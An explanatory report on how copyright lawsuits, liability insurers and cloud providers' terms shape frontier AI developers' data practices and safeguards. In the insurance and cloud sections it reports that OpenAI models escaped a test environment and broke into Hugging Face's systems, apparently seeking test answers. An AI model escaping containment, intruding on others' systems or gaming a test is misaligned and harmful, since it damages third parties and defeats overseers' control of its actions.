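Copyright cases have changed how developers get training data more than they have changed what models learn. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books, but it says it never used those books to train a model it released commercially, and it can still train on books it buys. Courts have controlled some other practices more directly. A court-approved agreement bars Anthropic from weakening its filters against reproducing song lyrics, and a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

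### What the judge decided in Bartz v. Anthropic

US copyright law normally requires permission to copy a book, and fair use is the main exception. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI cases mostly depend on purpose and market effect. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

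The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use. He ruled that building a digital library from books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building one from pirated books was not.

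Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Some of them may later write competing books, but copyright doesn't protect authors from that. He did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites, which it meant to keep permanently whether or not it trained on them.

The authors had not accused Claude of reproducing their books for users, so the ruling leaves that question open. It also doesn't bind other judges.

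### Why half a million books made settling attractive

In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirated collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. The final list, which excluded duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration, had 482,460 works. Owners of registered works can claim a fixed sum for each work instead of proving what they lost, so the total damages grow with the number of works on the list.

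| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Even a 2% chance of the maximum award had an expected cost of about $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the settlement. The maximum was also about 14 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2025, when the two sides signed the outline of a deal.

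A court would probably have cut an award that large. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that huge damages for a large class can raise constitutional problems. Anthropic had also asked an appeals court to review the decision to let the authors represent the rest of the class. If it had won, it would have faced claims only from the authors who had filed the suit. The authors therefore had good reason to settle too.

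Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed 91% of the works by then, as AP (2026) reported. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

### What Anthropic had to change

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. This change to its data can be traced to the lawsuit, and Anthropic paid heavily for it, but it may not have affected any model. In the settlement, Anthropic states that the training data for its commercially released language models included no part of LibGen or PiLiMi. That claim is convenient for the company, though lying about it in a court settlement would be very risky. The claim also doesn't mention Books3, another pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded.

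If the statement is true, the settlement removed nothing from the Claude models that people use. Some authors asked Martínez-Olguín to make Anthropic delete its models or stop training on scanned books, and she replied that these requests went beyond the settlement.

The settlement cost Anthropic about $3,100 per pirated title, hundreds of times the price of a second-hand copy. Copyright owners gave up only claims over past copying, so they can still sue if Anthropic pirates their books again or if Claude reproduces them.

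### Did developers start paying for data?

Anthropic had turned to buying books before Bartz sued, so the *Bartz* case can't have caused that change. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less willing to train on pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then bought millions of print books, many of them used, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Music publishers had sued Anthropic by then, and authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, so those lawsuits may have contributed.

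The new method was lawful but did little for authors, who earn nothing when someone buys a used copy. Anthropic had briefly asked publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse.

Meta was slower to change. Authors including Richard Kadrey sued it in July 2023 for training its Llama models on pirated books. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises testimony that Meta had no policy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system popular with pirates, until 2025, when it began requiring a manager's approval. In January 2025, 18 months after the authors sued, Meta's internal catalogue still listed the pirate library Anna's Archive as approved for Llama 4. The listing doesn't prove that Meta trained on the books, but it shows that the lawsuit hadn't led Meta to rule them out.

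Developers have also signed many licences since 2023. OpenAI made deals with the Associated Press in July 2023 and the publisher Axel Springer that December, both before the New York Times sued it. A 2024 deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Fear of lawsuits is one likely motive. But the deals also let ChatGPT show current news, which training on an old archive can't do, so at best their timing suggests a link to the copyright cases.

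In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per title for three years of AI training, split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic paid less per book in its settlement than that licence would have cost. A developer might conclude that copying first and paying later is cheaper, although another judge might not approve the same price.

The clearest link between a lawsuit and a licence comes from outside the frontier companies. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones, a much bigger change than deleting stored files.

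Licences can also weaken a developer's defence in later cases. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that a strong market for AI training licences already exists and that courts should count damage to it. Alsup had held that authors have no right to that market. But if more judges side with the rights holders, each deal a developer signs will help show that it could have paid for the rest of its data.

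### A court-enforced filter for song lyrics

In October 2023 Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, partly because Claude could reproduce their lyrics. They asked the court to make Anthropic keep its existing filters and to bar it from training future models on the lyrics. The two sides settled the filter question in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved that January.

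Anthropic must keep the filters on its current models and apply similar ones to new models and products. It can redesign them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic has to investigate and explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or say clearly that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the court.

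Anthropic already had the safeguard before the agreement, so the agreement's main effect is to make it last. Anthropic needs a court's permission to weaken its protection of song lyrics, whereas it could loosen its own safety policy in February 2026 without asking anyone. Universal told Music Business Worldwide that Anthropic was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the claims, although under the agreement's terms Anthropic admits nothing (*Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*).

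In March 2025 Lee denied the publishers' request for a ban on training, finding it too broad and saying they had not shown irreparable harm, as Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* reported.

Lee has since been considering whether training on the lyrics was fair use. At a hearing in October 2026, she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

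### Other judges disagree about training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, for very different reasons. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce a flood of competing books. He thought this damage to the market would often make training unlawful, but Meta won because the plaintiffs had presented no good evidence of it. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarizes the ruling on training as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering".

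The authors suing Meta asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal early. For now, the remaining dispute is whether Meta illegally shared pirated books with other BitTorrent users while downloading them, as Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the developer, Ross Intelligence, lost. Ross had built a legal search engine using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its own search service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

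Frontier developers can still argue after this ruling that training their models serves a new purpose, because Ross's system could only return passages from existing court opinions, whereas Claude and ChatGPT write new text. That argument will be harder to make where a chatbot competes with a source it was trained on.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model itself contains copies of its training data. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, and on 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Getty. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

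A week after the London ruling, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a music rights society, had shown that ChatGPT could repeat them. According to *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a legal tracker published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the court reasoned that the lyrics are "reproducibly included in the models". The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

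Both courts may be right about the facts, since a model can memorise a famous lyric without memorising a particular photograph. But the Munich court's reasoning would require deeper changes than a filter, which stops users from seeing a lyric but leaves it in the weights. A developer might have to license the song or train differently, for instance by removing repeated copies of the same text.

### The order to keep deleted chats

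A court changed how OpenAI handled data without deciding whether the company had infringed anyone's copyright. The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to users. The order did not cover some business customers.

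OpenAI had publicly opposed the order but complied, storing the chats separately and limiting access to them. When its general duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, it returned to its usual deletion practice. This is one of the best-documented changes traced to any of these institutions.

Under the order, OpenAI stored these chats as evidence for a lawsuit, and its users lost some privacy. The order had little to do with safety, though a developer can also use stored chats to investigate misuse, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

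### Does any of this make models safer?

These cases show that judges can make a developer destroy data, keep data and maintain a filter on future models. Those powers would be useful for safety, but copyright law gives judges reasons to use them that are unrelated to how dangerous the data is. For example, it protects a pirated romance novel but gives a judge no grounds to remove a dangerous virology paper that the developer has licensed.

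Copyright cases may indirectly help safety work. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent certain pirate libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Developers that expect such orders have a reason to record where each dataset came from and who approved it. The same records would help a safety team find and remove hazardous material.

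But lawsuits also discourage developers from telling the public what they train on. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and authors who sued the company used that against it. Its paper on Llama 2, published less than two weeks after they sued, described the data only in general terms. Competition is another possible explanation, since OpenAI had already declined to describe GPT-4's training data partly for that reason. Still, a developer's lawyers are unlikely to encourage it to name sources whose owners might sue. Outside researchers need that information to study what a model may have learned.

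The case against OpenAI could have a larger effect. The judge is still considering whether training was fair use, and the US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side, as Techdirt's *Fair use* reports. The Times has asked for GPT models that incorporate its work to be destroyed. If the judge finds infringement, he or she could award money instead, which seems much more likely. If OpenAI had to retrain its models, it would have to leave out the Times's articles but could keep everything else, including any material that makes the models dangerous.

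## Do insurers set safety conditions for frontier developers?

No insurer appears to have made a frontier developer change a model. Since January 2026, US insurers have mostly sought permission to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, which affects deployers more than developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less cover than they might need, so an insurer's threat to drop them would put only a small part of their protection at risk. One start-up requires companies to pass a safety audit before insuring them, but no frontier developer is known to have changed a system to pass.

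### Why an insurer might make AI safer

A liability insurer pays when its customer has to compensate someone for harm, so it makes more money if the customer is careful. Before selling a policy, it can inspect the customer, refuse coverage, or require the customer to meet a safety standard. It can also charge careful customers less, keep checking on everyone it insures, and refuse to pay if a customer breaks the policy's terms.

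Insurers also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. A brick house also protects its neighbours, which benefits a company that insures the whole street. Trout now works for an AI insurance start-up, but did the research before joining it.

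The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes more risk once someone else will pay. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if companies were already too careless. He thinks frontier developers are too careless because they are racing each other and can't lose more than they own.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. It would lose money by spending $200 million to remove the danger, though everyone else would gain. An insurer responsible for the full $100 billion would insist on the spending.

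### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

For insurers' safety conditions to work, insurers need some idea of how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Courts or lawmakers must make developers pay for the harm they cause, and developers must want cover enough to accept the conditions.

Insurers have little data on losses so far. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. One reason is that insurers can't see how customers use AI. Known losses range from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average would mean little.

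Trout replies that every new risk lacks data at first. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be much closer. AI risk should be easier to assess in one respect, because an insurer can attack a system to see how it fails. But developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors, and Trout considers the pace of change the real difficulty. Testing also requires access, and most insurers had none to Anthropic's Mythos models.

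Liability is uncertain too. Families and copyright owners have shown that lawsuits can be expensive for developers, but developers may also harm people who have no easy claim. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. CSIS reports that Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed. If a developer doesn't have to pay for an accident like this, its insurer has no financial reason to demand better containment.

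Insurers seem to improve safety most where the law is clear about who pays for harm. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout, although better machinery must have contributed.

### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released three exclusion endorsements for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion endorsement is an addition to a policy that removes a named kind of loss from cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these endorsements and a much broader one by the insurer W. R. Berkley.

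| Endorsement | Losses it removes | Where insurers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from generative AI | General liability policies |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI | General liability policies |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI | Cover for products and completed work |
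| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Nearly any loss from using or developing AI | Policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries |

More than 60 insurance groups have filed with state regulators to use AI exclusions, mostly Verisk's, according to CSIS. In April 2026, The Information found that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

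Approval of an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some insurers may avoid exclusions because customers would prefer a competitor's policy without one.

These endorsements do little to encourage safety even where insurers use them, because a hospital that tests its chatbot thoroughly loses the same cover as one that doesn't test it. Losing cover might lead some deployers to avoid AI or to ask developers for better safeguards, but few have enough bargaining power to get a frontier model changed.

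Berkley's exclusion defines AI as nearly any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs, which could include a spam filter. In *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the law firm Jones Day advises policyholders to fight overly broad readings of such wording, because courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly. It also notes that many ordinary policies still cover AI losses, such as a crash involving a self-driving car or discrimination by a hiring tool.

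### Policies that do cover AI

A few specialist insurers cover AI risks that other policies exclude. Munich Re and its customer agree on how accurate an AI system should be, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer in coverage for errors such as hallucinations, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

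Most of these policies are for deployers. The chief executive of Testudo, another specialist, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, based on high-level facts about a customer's business, how it uses AI, and which company's model it uses. An hour is too short for a serious inspection. But insurers that know which model a deployer uses could eventually charge more if the model has weak safeguards, and its developer would then start to lose customers. There is no public sign of this yet.

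The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to grow. That seems reasonable for deployers with ordinary risks, but a $50 million policy would do very little for a frontier developer facing billions of dollars in claims.

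### How much cover do OpenAI and Anthropic have?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of its sources said the real figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, 2025), but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times the $300 million figure.

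Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI had also discussed setting up a "captive", a separate company that insures its own parent, according to the Financial Times story excerpted in Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive is a sensible way to set money aside, but it doesn't provide independent inspection because the developer owns it.

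Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for its planned sale of shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic added that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this warning doesn't prove that an insurer turned Anthropic away.

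The filing has firmer evidence about past losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay the whole copyright settlement and that the cost of insuring directors and officers was rising. Earlier reports did not make clear how much of the settlement Anthropic would pay itself.

The small amount of cover limits what an insurer can demand. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $300 million in less than four days. If an insurer offering that much cover asked it to delay a model by a month, complying could easily cost more than the policy would pay out. Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model if its evaluations showed that the model needed more testing, but press accounts of the filing don't link such a decision to an insurer.

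Having a policy doesn't guarantee a payout either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social media products to be addictive. The families suing over chatbots also object to how the products were designed, so AI developers may have less protection against those suits than they expected.

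Developers also reduce their exposure through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the problem, and Anthropic's terms are comparable, according to CSIS. A clinic that paid OpenAI $20,000 and then lost a $2 million case over bad medical advice could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI under that clause. Copyright claims are an exception, because both developers promise to protect business customers against them. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its promises to compensate others have no upper limit.

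These caps weaken the case for using insurance to regulate developers, because they leave most of the loss with the deployer. The deployer's insurer would benefit from a safer model but has no contract with the developer. Developers still have some reason to buy insurance, because a cap in a customer's contract doesn't bind third parties harmed by the model.

Neither company publishes its insurance policies, so insurers may have set safety conditions privately. Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* to build the function "from the ground up", which suggests its insurance programme was still fairly basic. A developer might also accept an easy-to-meet condition, such as better record-keeping, without mentioning it.

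### AIUC-1, a safety standard tied to cover

AIUC has gone furthest towards the kind of private regulation that Trout describes. It will insure a company only if the company's AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, passes an audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and harm to society. Outside evaluators retest the agent every quarter.

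That makes it a more direct check than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which concerns how a company manages its AI work. Frequent tests should also catch problems that a new version introduces. Failures by certified agents lead to claims, which gives AIUC a reason to test agents properly, but it could also lose customers by failing too many agents.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. It trains its own voice models but is not a frontier developer in the sense used here. No one, including ElevenLabs, is publicly known to have changed a system to pass AIUC-1. Auditors may well have found faults that the company quietly fixed, but without a record of such a fix, the certificate counts as paper compliance.

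Some OpenAI and Anthropic researchers helped write AIUC's July 2026 report, though neither company is publicly involved in AIUC's certification. The report estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. AIUC sells a remedy for that problem, so the estimate deserves some caution.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because insurers first excluded computer-related losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that AI insurers should copy cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts for good security. It calls these a central reason many companies improved their defences, but offers no measurements.

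Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. Insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

Trout concedes that some insurers made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. They hired lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This might reduce the insurer's bill, but it left the company just as vulnerable.

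Trout thinks cyber insurers have improved recently. They now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on a few requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. This took about two decades, and insurers can still make a profit by pricing mainly on a company's size and industry. Trout argues that even crude pricing discourages risky growth, because premiums rise with a company's activity. That can't have much effect on a frontier developer while its premiums are tiny compared with its revenue.

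Insurers will also find it harder to set equivalent requirements for frontier models. An insurer can cheaply check whether a company uses two-step logins, but it needs specialists and access to the model to check whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The answer may also change with the next version.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Developers could then no longer go without cover, so their insurers would have real leverage. But insurers might refuse to sell policies large enough to matter. If they did, Trout would have the government more or less force them to offer cover through a shared company.

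He would prefer developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. Nuclear operators already have such a mutual. Subscribers have sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, so it might also reassure developers that federal law protects insurers from much antitrust law. But a mutual with only a handful of frontier developers would have few premiums to pool, and one large accident could exhaust it. Its members might also prefer lenient rules.

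A third option is a government backstop, in which the public pays for losses above a set amount. In its July report, AIUC sketched a version with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses beyond that. CSIS supports preparing such a layered scheme and introducing it in stages. The template is the US law on nuclear accidents, under which reactor operators carry their own insurance and then contribute to a shared fund.

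CSIS also explains why AI is a harder case than nuclear power. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Lawyers would argue over whether those losses counted as a single event. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of cover until January 2024, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. A backstop could also encourage recklessness if developers paid too little for it.

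The largest losses would exceed what any of these schemes could pay. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US about $16 trillion, more than 500 times a $30 billion fund. He argues that insurers' main contribution to catastrophic risk is prevention, because an insurer with a lot to lose will study the danger and demand safeguards.

That answer depends on how much the insurer stands to lose. In the earlier example, the developer had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and could remove the danger for $200 million. An insurer with a $300 million policy would have an expected loss of only $3 million, so it wouldn't insist on the precaution. A $30 billion fund would have an expected loss of $300 million and would want the precaution, even though it covered less than a third of the harm.

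But a fund of that size would lose $30 billion whether the disaster cost $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it would gain nothing from a safeguard that only kept a $50 billion disaster from growing. The government would have to require that safeguard itself.

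## Do cloud providers' terms constrain the developers they host?

Cloud providers' published terms seem to constrain frontier developers very little. No provider is publicly known to have suspended a frontier developer for breaking its rules, and the general policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google put almost no limits on how customers train AI. Often the developer sets the rules, and the cloud provider passes them on to the businesses that use the model. Cloud providers do have power over developers through investments and private computing contracts, but the known effects are mostly on where models run and who may sell them.

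### Renting, reselling and setting rules for users

A cloud company can be both a supplier and a distributor for the same developer. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic for training Claude, and it also offers its own customers access to finished Claude models through a service called Bedrock. Anthropic separately sets rules for everyone who uses Claude, including people who don't use it through a cloud provider.

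| Relation | Example | Whose rules apply | Who can cut off whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out computing power | Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's chips | The cloud's, plus a private contract | The cloud can cut off the developer |
| Reselling a finished model | A hospital uses Claude through Bedrock | The cloud's and the developer's | Either can cut off the hospital |
| Setting rules for users | A student uses Grok in xAI's own app | The developer's | The developer can cut off the student |

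A cloud provider has the most power over a developer when it rents out the computers the developer uses for training. It also has some power when it resells the developer's models, because it can refuse to offer one.

In two disputes from 2026 that could be mistaken for enforcement by a cloud provider, a developer acted against its own customer. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first such case. xAI was also facing suits that argued that the company was responsible.

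After SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said in August that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to its service terms (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*). But SpaceX also owns xAI, so OpenAI had a competitive reason too.

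### What the three policies forbid

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its acceptable use policy in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT (AWS, 2021). The policy doesn't mention AI. It prohibits customers from using AWS services to commit crime or fraud, violate other people's rights, promote violence or other serious harm, promote child sexual abuse, attack computer systems, or send spam. If a customer breaks the policy, Amazon may remove the offending material or disable access to it.

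Microsoft's list of bans is longer. Its customers also may not mine cryptocurrency, extract the weights of AI models in its services, or "replicate product functionality". Read literally, the last ban could cover any developer that trains a rival to Microsoft's Copilot on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. Microsoft probably did not mean that, and a large developer would negotiate an exception. The acceptable use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, a version of the terms from February 2025, does not contain the phrase. Microsoft can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it promises notice unless the matter is urgent.

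Google Cloud bans much the same conduct as Amazon, and also bars customers from testing its services for vulnerabilities without permission. Its policy applies to AI agents but does not mention training. Google can suspend or terminate the service.

Where these companies do restrict training, they are protecting their own products. With some exceptions, Microsoft bars customers from using its generative AI services to produce training data for a model that does substantially the same job as a Microsoft one. In 2023, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* contained a similar ban. A developer could obey both rules and still train a model that helps people make biological weapons.

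Microsoft has stricter rules for customers who build applications with its AI services. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct requires them to test their applications continuously and arrange human oversight. If an application acts on its own, people must be able to monitor it and step in. The code also bans erotic and romantic chatbots. That ban seems not to have blocked OpenAI's plan for erotic content in ChatGPT, because OpenAI, one of Azure's biggest customers, was renting computers for its own models rather than building on Microsoft's AI services.

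### How clouds pass on developers' rules

A business that uses Claude through Bedrock agrees to Anthropic's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not Amazon, as the seller. The customer must follow Anthropic's usage policy, use Claude only in countries Anthropic supports, and answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the model. The customer must not train a competing model. Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks these rules.

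Amazon itself sells some other models on Bedrock, including Alibaba's Qwen, but it still attaches the maker's licence. Microsoft likewise requires customers who use Grok on Foundry, its service for building with AI models, to follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and it gives xAI the right to enforce that policy. Meta can enforce a ban on using its Llama models for warfare or espionage. The image-model maker Black Forest Labs requires customers to filter or review what its models produce and to monitor for abuse.

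These terms probably do more for safety than the clouds' general policies, because they reach thousands of deployers the developer would never deal with directly. But they can also hinder safety work. Mistral's terms on Foundry forbid customers from testing its models for vulnerabilities, which an outside researcher might want to do.

### The nearest cases of enforcement

No cloud provider has publicly enforced its terms against a frontier developer, perhaps because developers have complied or because clouds have settled problems privately. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have been a good test, because Amazon and Microsoft both ban customers from using their services to break into other people's computers. OpenAI could have replied that it never told the models to break in. No cloud is known to have penalised OpenAI, but that means little without knowing which company's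 computers the models were running on.

Cloud providers have acted against other customers. In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. A cloud provider can therefore shut down a customer's whole business. But Parler was a small customer, and AWS acted within days of the attack on the US Capitol, when public pressure was intense.

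In 2025 Microsoft acted against a much more powerful customer, an Israeli military unit. In August the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza. After the report, it reviewed its business records and found support for parts of the story. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services involved, because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

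Microsoft gave up revenue and annoyed a government, so it was probably not acting just for show, although employees had also been protesting for months. But it learned of the problem from journalists, because it promises not to read what customers store. The same promise would make it hard for a cloud provider to police training, since it can see how many chips a developer is using and for how long, but not what the model is learning.

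The closest case involving a frontier developer is Microsoft's handling of Grok. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 in May 2025. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI released Grok 4 a day later. Microsoft put the new model through extra safety testing, which delayed its general release to Azure customers by over two months, until late September. Microsoft also switched on its own content filter by default. However, xAI sold Grok 4 directly the whole time, and there is no sign that it retrained the model to satisfy Microsoft.

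A cloud provider can modify an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. In April 2025, Microsoft published its own retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model, leaving DeepSeek's original unchanged. Microsoft said its version answered more politically sensitive questions and produced less harmful content.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, so Anthropic was renting from a direct competitor. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they made Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. The blogger Willison quotes another post in which Musk said SpaceX could take its computers back if a customer's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity".

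That would be the most explicit safety condition any cloud has placed on a frontier developer. But Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't include the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

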